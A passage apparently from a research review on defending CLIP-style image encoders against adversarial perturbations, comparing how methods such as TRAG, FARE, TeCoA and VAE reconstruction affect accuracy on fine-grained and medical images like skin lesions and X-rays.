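Current encoders may lose fine distinctions well before they reach these limits. With TRAG, accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 97.3% to 95.7% for the broad categories of STL-10, but from 83.5% to 62.8% for types of food and from 58.6% to 45.3% for car models. Much of the loss evidently comes from retraining on a limited set of pictures, and adversarial training can add to it. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, ordinary fine-tuning without attacks lowered CLIP's accuracy on food from 83.9% to 64.9%,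 while adversarial training lowered it to 55.3% with FARE and 30.0% with TeCoA.

The choice of anchor should matter here. TeCoA pulls all images of a class towards the same caption, so nothing in its training objective preserves differences within the class. FARE gives the scan with the lesion and the scan without it separate targets, so it should preserve the distinction if the original encoder made it.

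Liu and colleagues tested their correction on six medical datasets with BioMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on biomedical images. Average accuracy on unaltered images barely changed, from 44.9% to 44.6%, while accuracy on images altered by at most 1/255 rose from 0.1% to 34.0%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 35.6% to 32.5% for skin lesions and from 72.5% to 69.0% for chest X-rays, but a gain of 7 points on knee X-rays made up for most of the difference.

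Redrawing a scan is riskier still, because a VAE may smooth away a faint lesion or draw one that was never there. In Akbarian and colleagues' test on everyday photographs, reconstructing an unaltered image lowered its embedding's average similarity to the original to 0.93, a distance of about 0.37. A lesion that moves the embedding by less than that could easily get lost. One could test this by measuring how far the embedding moves between paired scans that differ only in a small lesion, with and without each defence.
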